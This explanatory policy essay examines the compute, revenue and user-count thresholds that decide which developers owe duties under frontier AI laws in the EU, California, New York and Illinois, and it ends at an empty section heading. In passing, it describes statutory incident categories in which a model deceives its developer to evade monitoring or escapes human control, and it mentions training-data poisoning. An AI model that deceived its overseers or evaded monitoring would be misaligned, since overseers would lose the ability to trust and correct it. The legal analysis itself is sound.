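# Revenue, compute-spending and user-count thresholds for AI developer obligations

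## What a coverage threshold measures and what it switches on

A coverage threshold is a number in a law that decides whether a developer, an AI model or an online service owes the law's duties. Legislators rely heavily on such numbers in frontier AI laws, which address the risk that the most capable general-purpose AI systems help cause mass casualties or very large damage. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. In the United States, California's governor signed a frontier AI law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed one that December. Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The three state laws share one template, with closely matching definitions and core duties, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

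The duties are similar across jurisdictions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by a Washington research institute, finds that all of them centre on a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. The state laws require large developers to publish this framework and follow it. Developers must release a transparency report with each new model, describing at least what the model is for and what restrictions apply to its use. They must also report serious incidents to a state agency, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Of the three states, only Illinois also requires a yearly audit, starting on January 1, 2028, in which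 an outside body checks whether the developer has complied.

These duties cost developers money and staff time, and they give officials and the public information they would otherwise lack. The definition of who owes the duties therefore determines who bears these costs and who is watched. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which officials compare one quantity with one value and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Such thresholds are much older than AI. American labor law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain recordkeeping, and American banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. Drafters of AI laws want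 both to exempt small developers and to scrutinize large ones more closely.

### Training compute and the frontier developer

The state laws apply to foundation models. California and Illinois define a foundation model in the same words, as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

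During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, as it works through the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Policy papers sometimes expand the abbreviation as operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, but the laws count total operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centers at the time, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, roughly 10,000 such chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in all three state laws.

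The total depends on which computing is counted. California and Illinois count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust a model's behavior or improve its skills. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only the main run, partly because the later rounds usually added about 1 percent. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, reported industry estimates of 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to grow. They also listed questions that any definition has to answer, such as whether to count the computing that produced artificial training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved point. These choices matter only for models close to the threshold, where they could decide whether a model crosses it.

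The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The duties can therefore apply to a developer before the model is finished.

Laws that set a size test usually add together the figures of affiliates, which are companies under common control, such as a parent and its subsidiaries. Otherwise, a developer could split its business into pieces that each fall below the threshold. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation, cite the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to break large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers would find it harder to split up, because there are few firms at the frontier and a sudden reorganization at one of them would be conspicuous.

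### Model, developer, service

A threshold can measure the model, the developer or the service.

Training compute measures the model, and a test that uses it is a model-based test. So is a test of compute cost, the price in dollars of the computing that went into training. An entity-based test measures the developer, by its revenue, its spending on AI or the number of people it employs. User counts measure the service that people actually reach, whoever built the model underneath. The best-known line of that sort is the EU's 45 million average monthly users, which lawmakers wrote with online platforms and search engines in mind. (Bommasani and colleagues sort the options a little differently. They file training compute under the cost of development, and keep "model-level" for properties such as scores on a test of hacking ability.)

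A company can be large by one of these measures and small by another. For example, a firm with a few hundred staff can train an enormous model. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download may have a huge number of users but no way to count them.

The measures also differ in when a developer can know them. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it. It knows last year's revenue once the accounts close, and it learns its user numbers only after release. This timing limits which duties a threshold can trigger. As Bommasani and colleagues observe, it is hard to require a developer to handle training data in a particular way if it discovers that it exceeds the threshold only after the model is public.

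Companies that rent out computing can in principle confirm how much of it a customer used, and auditors already review many firms' revenue. These outside checks matter because self-assessment has a poor record. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which firms did nothing and outsiders could not easily tell which firms were exempt and which were breaking the rule.

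### Combining tests with "and" and "or"

Drafters can combine several tests in one definition, and whether they join them with "and" or "or" matters as much as the numbers. Corvane, an invented example, is a young developer funded mostly by investors. The thresholds in the table come from existing laws, except the spending threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan offered as an illustration.

| What the test measures | Corvane's figure | The line | Result |
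|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of its largest model | 2 × 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | Above |
| Revenue last year, with affiliates | $300 million | $500 million | Below |
| Spending on AI research and development last year | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | Above |
| Average monthly users in the EU | 20 million | 45 million | Below |

If a law applies to developers that pass the compute threshold *and* the revenue threshold, it does not cover Corvane, which fails on revenue. If the law uses *or* instead, it covers Corvane, because compute alone is enough. Drafters can also combine the two, for example by requiring a developer to pass the compute threshold *and* either the revenue *or* the spending threshold. That law would cover Corvane, which passes on compute and spending.

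Whatever the numbers are, each condition added with "and" can only shrink the class of covered firms, and each one added with "or" can only enlarge it. A firm can avoid an "and" test by staying below just one threshold, so Corvane could train ever larger models without taking on any obligations as long as its sales stayed below the revenue threshold. Under an "or" test, it would have to stay below every threshold.

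Legislative drafters have used both forms. The state laws use "and" to define large frontier developers, which have passed the compute line and also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the state Senate in February 2026, used "or", so a model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if its compute cost exceeded $100 million. A developer of a qualifying model would have gained protection from liability for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and kept to the protocol. Crossing a threshold usually brings a burden, but firms have a reason to want to cross one that brings a privilege.

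### Tiers

A tiered law sets more than one threshold and imposes heavier duties above the higher ones. The EU has two thresholds, both based on training compute. According to CSIS, developers of models above 10^23 operations must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy, and those above 10^25 must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft.

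In the American states, the lower tier of obligations depends on the model, and the upper tier depends on the developer as well. Under California's act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers that pass the revenue line must also have a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments. CSIS describes the act as covering only these larger developers, which is narrower than the text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two tiers and puts the annual audit in the upper one. Corvane would be in the lower tier in both states.

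With tiers, obligations increase less at each threshold, so the choice of where to set it is somewhat less contentious. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the group's draft, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) complain that debates about AI laws too often get stuck on whether one number is too burdensome for one kind of firm. They suggest that legislators keep the number and use other tools. A carve-out excludes a named group, such as small businesses, altogether. An exemption process lets a developer ask for relief case by case, for instance because its model has been in use for months without contributing to the risk that the law addresses.

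### Two kinds of error

Every threshold covers some developers whose work is harmless and misses some whose work is dangerous. Lawyers call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion, and statisticians call them false positives and false negatives. One problem is that risk rises gradually, while a threshold is a sharp line. Arnold and Bernardo compare it to a speed limit, which governments set even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. The more serious problem is that the threshold relies on a proxy. Nobody can measure a model's danger as directly as revenue, so lawmakers measure something else and hope it correlates with danger.

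A false positive burdens both the developer and the regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, warns that a small startup without the capacity for even a light audit might give up on launching a product. Few officials understand the technology, and the time they spend on a harmless firm is unavailable for other work. A false negative leaves officials without information where they most need it. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in the California bill that Newsom vetoed that month.

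Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler write that a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. Combining tests involves the same tradeoff. Adding a revenue condition with "and" exempts Corvane from the law, which is a gain if its model is harmless and a serious loss if it is dangerous, and we can't tell which from its four figures. To reduce both errors at once, legislators need a measurement that tracks the danger more closely.

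A coverage threshold could be based on tests of what a model can do. Such tests measure risk more directly, but a developer can run them only once the model exists, and experts still disagree about which results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Compute, revenue and spending are cruder measures, but they are easier to administer and a firm can predict whether it will be covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains their popularity with lawmakers this way.

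A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Heim and Koessler found that training compute was rising about fourfold a year, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models covers more and more of them, including many that have proved safe. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so capable models can fall below the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo consider it entirely plausible that a single threshold could end up both covering models it shouldn't and missing models it should cover. California requires its Department of Technology to assess the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, and the threshold stays the same until the legislature acts.

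How much error is tolerable depends on which obligations the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler would use training compute as a first filter. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and examine its model, and the results would determine which safeguards it must adopt. A false positive then means some extra paperwork. If crossing the threshold directly triggers a yearly audit, the same mistake is much more burdensome, and legislators have more reason to set the threshold high and accept some false negatives. California's legislators wrote in their act that they wished to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote that such companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case the state may need another law.

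## Is the size of a firm a good reason to exempt it?

The economic case for exempting small firms begins with compliance costs that are about the same for firms of any size. A developer with 20 employees and one with 20,000 both have to study the statute, write a safety framework and find someone to deal with the regulator. If the rule prevents less harm at smaller firms, then below some size its costs exceed its benefits. The legal scholar C. Steven Bradford expressed this argument as a formula in *Does Size Matter?* (2004).

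### Fixed costs and the break-even size

In the simplest version, C is the fixed yearly cost of complying, q is the firm's output, and b is the harm that the rule prevents for each unit of output. Covering the firm prevents harm worth b × q and costs C. The law should therefore exempt any firm with

q < C/b

Suppose compliance costs a firm $500,000 a year and the rule prevents one cent of harm for every dollar of the firm's annual sales. The break-even size is $500,000 / 0.01, or $50 million in sales. Covering a firm with $20 million in sales would prevent $200,000 of harm at a cost of $500,000, for a net loss of $300,000. Covering a firm with $1 billion in sales would prevent $10 million of harm at the same cost.

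Bradford also allows for costs that grow with the firm. If these come to a per unit of output, the law should exempt firms with q < C/(b − a). At a fifth of a cent per dollar of sales, the break-even size in the example rises to $62.5 million. (If a is larger than b, the rule costs more than it achieves at every size, and nobody should have to follow it.)

Exemptions also have costs, because officials have to police them, firms have to work out whether they qualify, and some firms will rearrange their business to qualify. If these costs add up to $50,000 per exempt firm, the $50 million threshold in the first example should fall to $45 million. Bradford concludes that when these costs are high enough, the best policy is to exempt no one.

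The evidence on how compliance costs vary with firm size is mixed. Bradford cites an estimate that American firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on complying with federal rules in 2000, 60 percent more than larger firms. Trebbi and Zhang, as reported in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition*, found instead that the share of labor costs spent on compliance rises until a firm has about 500 employees, where it is 40 to 50 percent higher than at the smallest firms, and then falls. Part of that rise may occur because the smallest firms are already exempt from many rules. Bradford makes the same criticism of the older studies, many of which compare large firms under a full rule with small firms under a weaker one.

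*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) found that lighter rules for small firms can sometimes work better than a uniform rule. When compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, a tiered rule may leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

### How firms respond to the line

The formula treats each firm's output as fixed, but a firm near the threshold can choose to stay under it. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow 2017) models this choice. Regulated firms pay a fixed cost plus a cost per unit, and they cause some harm per unit, but less than exempt firms do. The most productive firms exceed the threshold and comply. A middle group keeps its output exactly at the threshold to stay exempt, and the least productive firms would produce less than that even without the regulation.

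A firm that shrinks to escape regulation can do more or less harm than before. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units, each causing $3 of harm, then cuts production to 50 units to become exempt. Total harm falls from $300 to $250 if each unregulated unit causes $5 of harm, but rises to $400 if each causes $8.

Kaplow finds that it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. An exemption lets in unproductive firms that could not afford to operate under the rule. If their unregulated output is harmful enough, society is better off without them, and compliance costs would keep them out. Higher compliance costs also don't always justify a higher exemption threshold. A firm that is indifferent between complying and shrinking to qualify for the exemption would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking as it would lose in profit on the forgone output. These amounts cancel,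 so the net effect on society is the change in harm.

The best-known evidence that firms stop growing at a regulatory threshold comes from France, where many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A firm that size must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, appoint a union representative and send the labor ministry detailed information on its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but in France there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a valley just above it. The United States has no bulge at that size.

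Garicano and colleagues used the bulge, the valley and the shortage of larger firms to estimate that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor would. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because they paid lower wages without bearing the cost of the rules. The bulge is visible in the raw counts, but the loss figures are less certain because they come from a model of how firms and wages would look without the rules.

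Garicano and colleagues also found that the burden was mainly a cost per worker and much less a fixed cost. This weakens the economic case for the French exemption, because the break-even size falls as the fixed cost, C, falls.

American securities law has had similar effects. Kaplow cites work by Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who found that firms stayed small to avoid stricter reporting requirements, and by Holder, Karim and Robin, who found that such firms' reports were worse than those of only moderately larger firms. Kaplow also cites evidence that American production shifted toward new small plants, which officials rarely inspected, and that this contributed to worse air quality. The exemption in that case moved some of the pollution to plants the rule did not cover.

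Bunching does not always reduce output much. *Threshold-based-exemption in environmental regulation and firms dynamics*, a study of polluting firms, finds that 40 percent of them benefit from an exemption and that firms cluster around the threshold, mostly because of new entrants. In its model of California's carbon market, removing the exemption raises output by only 0.05 percent.

How much AI developers would bunch just below a revenue threshold depends on what they would give up by not growing past it. Suppose that passing $500 million in revenue brings duties costing $2 million a year, and that a developer earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. Stopping at $500 million is more profitable only if the developer's revenue would otherwise have ended up below $510 million. A company on course to double its revenue would not hold back. The range of revenues where stopping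 makes sense would be wider if the duties were much more expensive or delayed the release of a profitable model.

A compute threshold may be easier to stay under, because a developer plans the size of each training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit unclear definitions of training compute to keep models just below the threshold. They add that regulators, knowing this, might start auditing training practices, which would take staff time on both sides without making anyone safer.

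### When the danger lies in the model

Bradford's case for exemptions holds whether or not harm rises in proportion to firm size. Richard Pierce, a critic of small-business exemptions, argued that small firms cause more than their share of harm, while Ralph Nader and others said the same of big business. Bradford shows that a break-even size exists in both cases, because a firm with almost no output causes almost no harm but still has to pay the fixed cost of complying.

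That assumption can fail for AI. A developer with no customers may have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a thief or a rogue employee could misuse it before the developer has sold anything. The formula then needs another term. Let D be the expected yearly harm that the rule prevents regardless of the firm's sales. The law should now exempt firms with

q < (C − D)/b

With the earlier figures of $500,000 for C and one cent for b, the line moves quickly as D rises:

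| Harm prevented regardless of sales (D) | Exempt firms with sales below |
|---|---|
| $0 | $50 million |
| $100,000 | $40 million |
| $400,000 | $10 million |
| $500,000 or more | No exemption |

D can be large even when a disaster is unlikely. If a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and compliance lowers its yearly probability by 1 in 5,000, D is $2 million, four times the cost of complying. A developer of such a model should be covered even if it has no revenue. If compliance lowers the probability by only 1 in 1 million, D is $10,000 and the threshold barely changes.

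Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so legislators can't use the formula to choose a number, but they can use it to work out what they need to know about a developer. Most small developers probably should be exempt, since their models add little to what others have already released. That reason depends on their models rather than their size, so it doesn't apply to a small developer whose model is among the most capable.

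Bradford's advice on measuring size supports the same conclusion. Size should usually be measured by the quantity that the rule's benefits increase with, such as hours worked for a minimum wage, dollars raised for securities disclosure, or pollutants discharged for an environmental rule. If that quantity is hard to measure, a proxy such as sales is acceptable, provided the two are strongly correlated. Sales are a doubtful proxy for what a model can do, particularly at a young company that spends investors' money on training long before it has many customers.

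Measures of a firm's size are a better proxy for other harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on. Attackers might trick it into revealing private information, or plant malicious text in its training data so that it malfunctions later. Failures could spread through the economy even if the underlying model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. The original formula suits such harm fairly well because the harm grows with use.

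Bradford argues that the risk of driving startups out of business, which people often cite to defend exemptions, isn't enough to justify one. If regulating a firm prevents more harm than it costs, including the value lost if the firm closes, the firm should be regulated even if it can't survive. Firms may also be able to comply more cheaply by merging. In Bradford's example, five firms would each pay 100 to comply and each prevent 90 of harm, which seems to justify exempting them. If they merged at a cost of 50, the combined firm would pay 350 to prevent 450 of harm, so covering them would produce a net gain of 50.

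Bradford notes that any loss of competition counts as a drawback of merging. That loss could be large in AI, where there are already few developers at the frontier. It may be a reason to make compliance cheaper for newcomers, for instance with standard documents. Bradford mentions that small employers buy ready-made pension plans to reduce their compliance costs, since the seller can spread the cost of designing the plans over many clients.

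The threat of a lawsuit also does little to restrain a small firm that could cause billions of dollars in harm, because the firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. Kaplow points out that this is a standard argument for regulating firms before they cause harm, but that lawmakers often exempt the firms it applies to most.

### Regulating developers or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for measuring the developer rather than the model, although measuring the model seems natural if that is where the danger lies. They propose that a law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI (for example, $1 billion a year) and that its duties should cover everything risky the company does.

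Part of their case is that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a powerful algorithm badly and let a foreign government steal it, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to watch for such risks. Models that may not be alarming alone could also be dangerous together. One of their examples is a company with a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks sensitive information about biology and a much weaker model that has it. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise the same problem, since each could fall far below a compute threshold.

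Their other main complaint is that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it uses more computing power and time to answer a question, and none of that computing counts as training. AI that does AI research would complicate matters further. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because of its origin, and whether the answer should change if people did much of the work. A legislature could answer these questions, but the rules would be intricate and might soon be out of date.

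Some supporters of regulating AI companies rather than individual models compare AI developers to banks. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a bank's safe product can turn risky overnight if something fails elsewhere in the bank, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI company also keeps changing its models and the software around them. If the law attaches duties to each new model, someone has to decide how much change makes a model new. A law that covers the company can simply require it to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found.

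*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks earlier, advises nearly the opposite, calling generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable under current conditions. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that showed how a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model. The report adds that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees, while thresholds based on those measures might cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

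The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the report warns about customary measures that take no account of how the AI industry works. Spending on AI research and development describes the developer, but it is specific to AI. A supermarket chain with a chatbot project would fall below Ball and Ramakrishnan's line, and an AI company with few employees and a large research budget could be above it. The report's criticism applies more to a test of total revenue. The three state laws combine that test with a compute test, which excludes the supermarket chain but still leaves out a small developer with a dangerous model.

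The report starts from the principle that a threshold should match the purpose of the law. Legislators can base a threshold on headcount or revenue to protect startups. American workplace safety rules, for example, excuse businesses with 10 or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records. Legislators can use test results for a dangerous ability to prevent its misuse, and they can look at how many people use a model and what they use it for to guard against large-scale disruption. This is close to Bradford's advice to measure size along the dimension where the benefits increase.

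The measure that best fits the law's purpose may not be the most practical. Training compute is comparatively easy to estimate and check, but it is a poor indicator of how widely people use a model, and models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of it. The report therefore advises against using compute alone and suggests it as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do. Test results and real-world impact are closer to the law's purpose but harder to measure.

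More than 60 people and organizations commented on the draft. Some defended compute thresholds as necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more strongly, but everyone who discussed the thresholds agreed that they have significant flaws. The final version is more critical of relying on compute alone.

The report also recommends that officials be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its threshold. It cites the EU's AI Act, which starts from training compute but lets the regulator consider other evidence, including test results, the size of the training data and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss. A provision like this could cover some small developers without covering all of them, although it makes coverage harder to predict.

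Ball and Ramakrishnan address the objection that companies would avoid their proposed threshold by dividing their spending among several legal entities. They reply that American law has long had ways to deal with this. Courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company's obligations, labor law can treat closely connected businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests for who controls a firm. They expect these tools to work especially well because there are so few companies at the frontier.

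Ball and Ramakrishnan find the other objection more worrying. Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders would miss most of the developers involved. They concede that their approach might then be inadequate, but maintain that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents.

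They admit to having no very good answer for the remaining developers. If only a manageable number of firms were building the dangerous systems, a second entity-based law might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident in recommending heavy investment to make critical infrastructure harder to attack.

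Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is a good defense of regulating large developers, but it does not justify exempting small ones. They discuss a compromise that would help, in which a law applies to any developer, whatever its size, that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations, and imposes duties on the whole organization. OpenAI's smaller models would be covered because of its larger ones, and a startup that trained a frontier model would be covered even if it had few sales. The law would still miss a small developer whose model reached dangerous abilities with less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a law would keep some of the faults of compute thresholds, but they consider it a sensible intermediate step.

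## Revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Newsom signed in September 2025, started out close to the compromise that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, describes the bill as it stood on July 8, 2025. It applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. These developers also had duties for their other foundation models, and had to explain how they excluded any of them from their safety protocols. On July 9, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, presented it as a requirement for the largest AI companies, with training compute as the proxy for company size at that stage.

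### How California arrived at $500 million

On July 16, the Assembly committee proposed adding the revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A developer with less than $100 million in annual revenue would have been exempt from the bill, however powerful its model.

By September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, lists the increase among 13 changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. The same round of changes removed the yearly independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted covered developers' foundation models below 10^26 operations, which the July version had included, from the main duties. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more business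 groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, which would have to comply, supported it.

The September version was stricter in one respect, because it gave developers below the revenue line a short list of duties of their own. The effect on a developer with a model above 10^26 operations therefore depends on its revenue:

| Annual revenue | July amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | No duties | Lighter duties |
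| $100 million to $500 million | All duties | Lighter duties |
| More than $500 million | All duties | All duties |

Developers in the middle row gained the most from the change. The higher revenue threshold did not help the largest companies, but they did benefit from the removal of the audits and the lower penalties.

The legislature also made the threshold harder to change. The July bill would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, so that the term kept up with the technology and applied to well-resourced developers at the frontier. An attorney general who concluded that developers with fewer resources, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk would have had to promptly send the legislature a plan for managing it, but could not have brought those developers under the law on their own authority.

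The enacted law leaves any change to the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. According to the department's web page on the process, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the California law's purposes allow. Its list does not include the separate duty to warn about risky small developers.

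The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline. As of August 2026, the state's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no recommendations. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that deciding which companies the law should cover is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

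### What the definition counts

The statute's upper tier consists of large frontier developers. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, these are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

The developer must first be a frontier developer. It becomes one on the first day of a training run for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

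Gross revenue means sales before costs, so a company can lose billions of dollars a year and still meet the revenue threshold. Money from investors is not revenue, so a developer that raises $3 billion by selling shares but sells no products has gross revenue of zero.

The revenue also doesn't have to come from AI. In *More on SB 53*, a critique of the bill written shortly before its final passage, technology policy analyst Neil Chilson points out that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. Chilson argues that this gives them a reason to license a model instead of building one, but concedes that almost all of them would do that anyway because frontier models are expensive and difficult to build.

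Many big companies will license a model and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Whether the law covers them isn't immediately obvious, because it counts the computing for both the original training run and the fine-tuning toward a model's total. Chilson reads the law as excluding them, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing that person used, and a bank that fine-tunes someone else's model has used very little. This seems the better reading, although the statute doesn't say so explicitly.

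Because affiliates' revenue counts, a new lab that a technology giant owns outright is in the upper tier from the start of its first frontier training run. The giant's revenue doesn't count if it has only a minority stake that doesn't give it control. The definitions don't say how large a stake amounts to control, which could matter a great deal for a young lab with one dominant investor.

The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's status is fixed every January 1 and lasts for twelve months, whatever happens to its sales in the meantime. A developer whose revenue falls from $600 million to $400 million leaves the upper tier the following January, even if its models are as capable as before.

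### What developers owe above and below the line

The committee's September analysis sets out the duties in each tier:

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | Nothing | Write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, and publish any material change with reasons within 30 days |
| Releasing a model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, with a website and a way to make contact | Summarize the catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
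| Using a model internally | Nothing | Send the state a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
| Employees | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |

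A catastrophic risk here is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

The release report in the lower tier covers basic product information. A small developer must state which languages its model supports, but it need not say whether it checked the model for dangerous abilities, and nothing in the lower tier requires such a check. The report is due only when the developer makes the model available to others, so a small lab that keeps a frontier model to itself, perhaps to speed up its own research, does not have to publish anything about it.

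That leaves incident reports as the state's main source of information about small developers. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law require that harm has already occurred: theft or alteration of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of the model that kills or injures someone. The fourth can arise before anybody is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The July bill would have treated any theft of the weights as an incident. Under the law as enacted, if a thief copied a startup's frontier model, the startup would have nothing to report until someone was harmed.

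### New York and Illinois adopt the same line

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The original act set thresholds for computing and its cost but had no revenue test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* reports that Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and that they take effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, which counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the preceding calendar year.

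New York places more obligations than California does on large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, explains that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its main owners. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the costs of running a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Operating without a current statement can cost it $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid fees.

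The lower tier is similar to California's, except that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and the act has no whistleblower protections. Unlike California, New York also exempts universities doing academic research. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The new office could make the lower tier more demanding without new legislation, because it has broad authority to write rules and may require additional reports. Changing the $500 million revenue threshold would be harder because it is set in the statute. From January 2028, the office must report every year, including any changes to the law it recommends.

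Illinois Senate Bill 315, which passed the legislature on May 29, 2026, uses the same $500 million threshold as California's law and defines affiliates in the same words. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill's requirement for a yearly outside audit of large frontier developers as the first of its kind. California's legislators had considered an audit requirement but removed it in the same amendments that raised the revenue threshold.

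Illinois uses the $500 million threshold to decide which companies must have an annual audit, but California's legislators chose that figure to soften opposition to a law without audits. An audit is probably a much bigger burden than publishing a framework, because an auditor has to examine the company's records and question its staff every year. The shared threshold is convenient for companies, which need to work out their status only once. But if $500 million is the wrong figure, it is wrong in three states, and a state that corrects it will lose the uniformity that New York amended its law to achieve.

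### A lab with no revenue until late 2027

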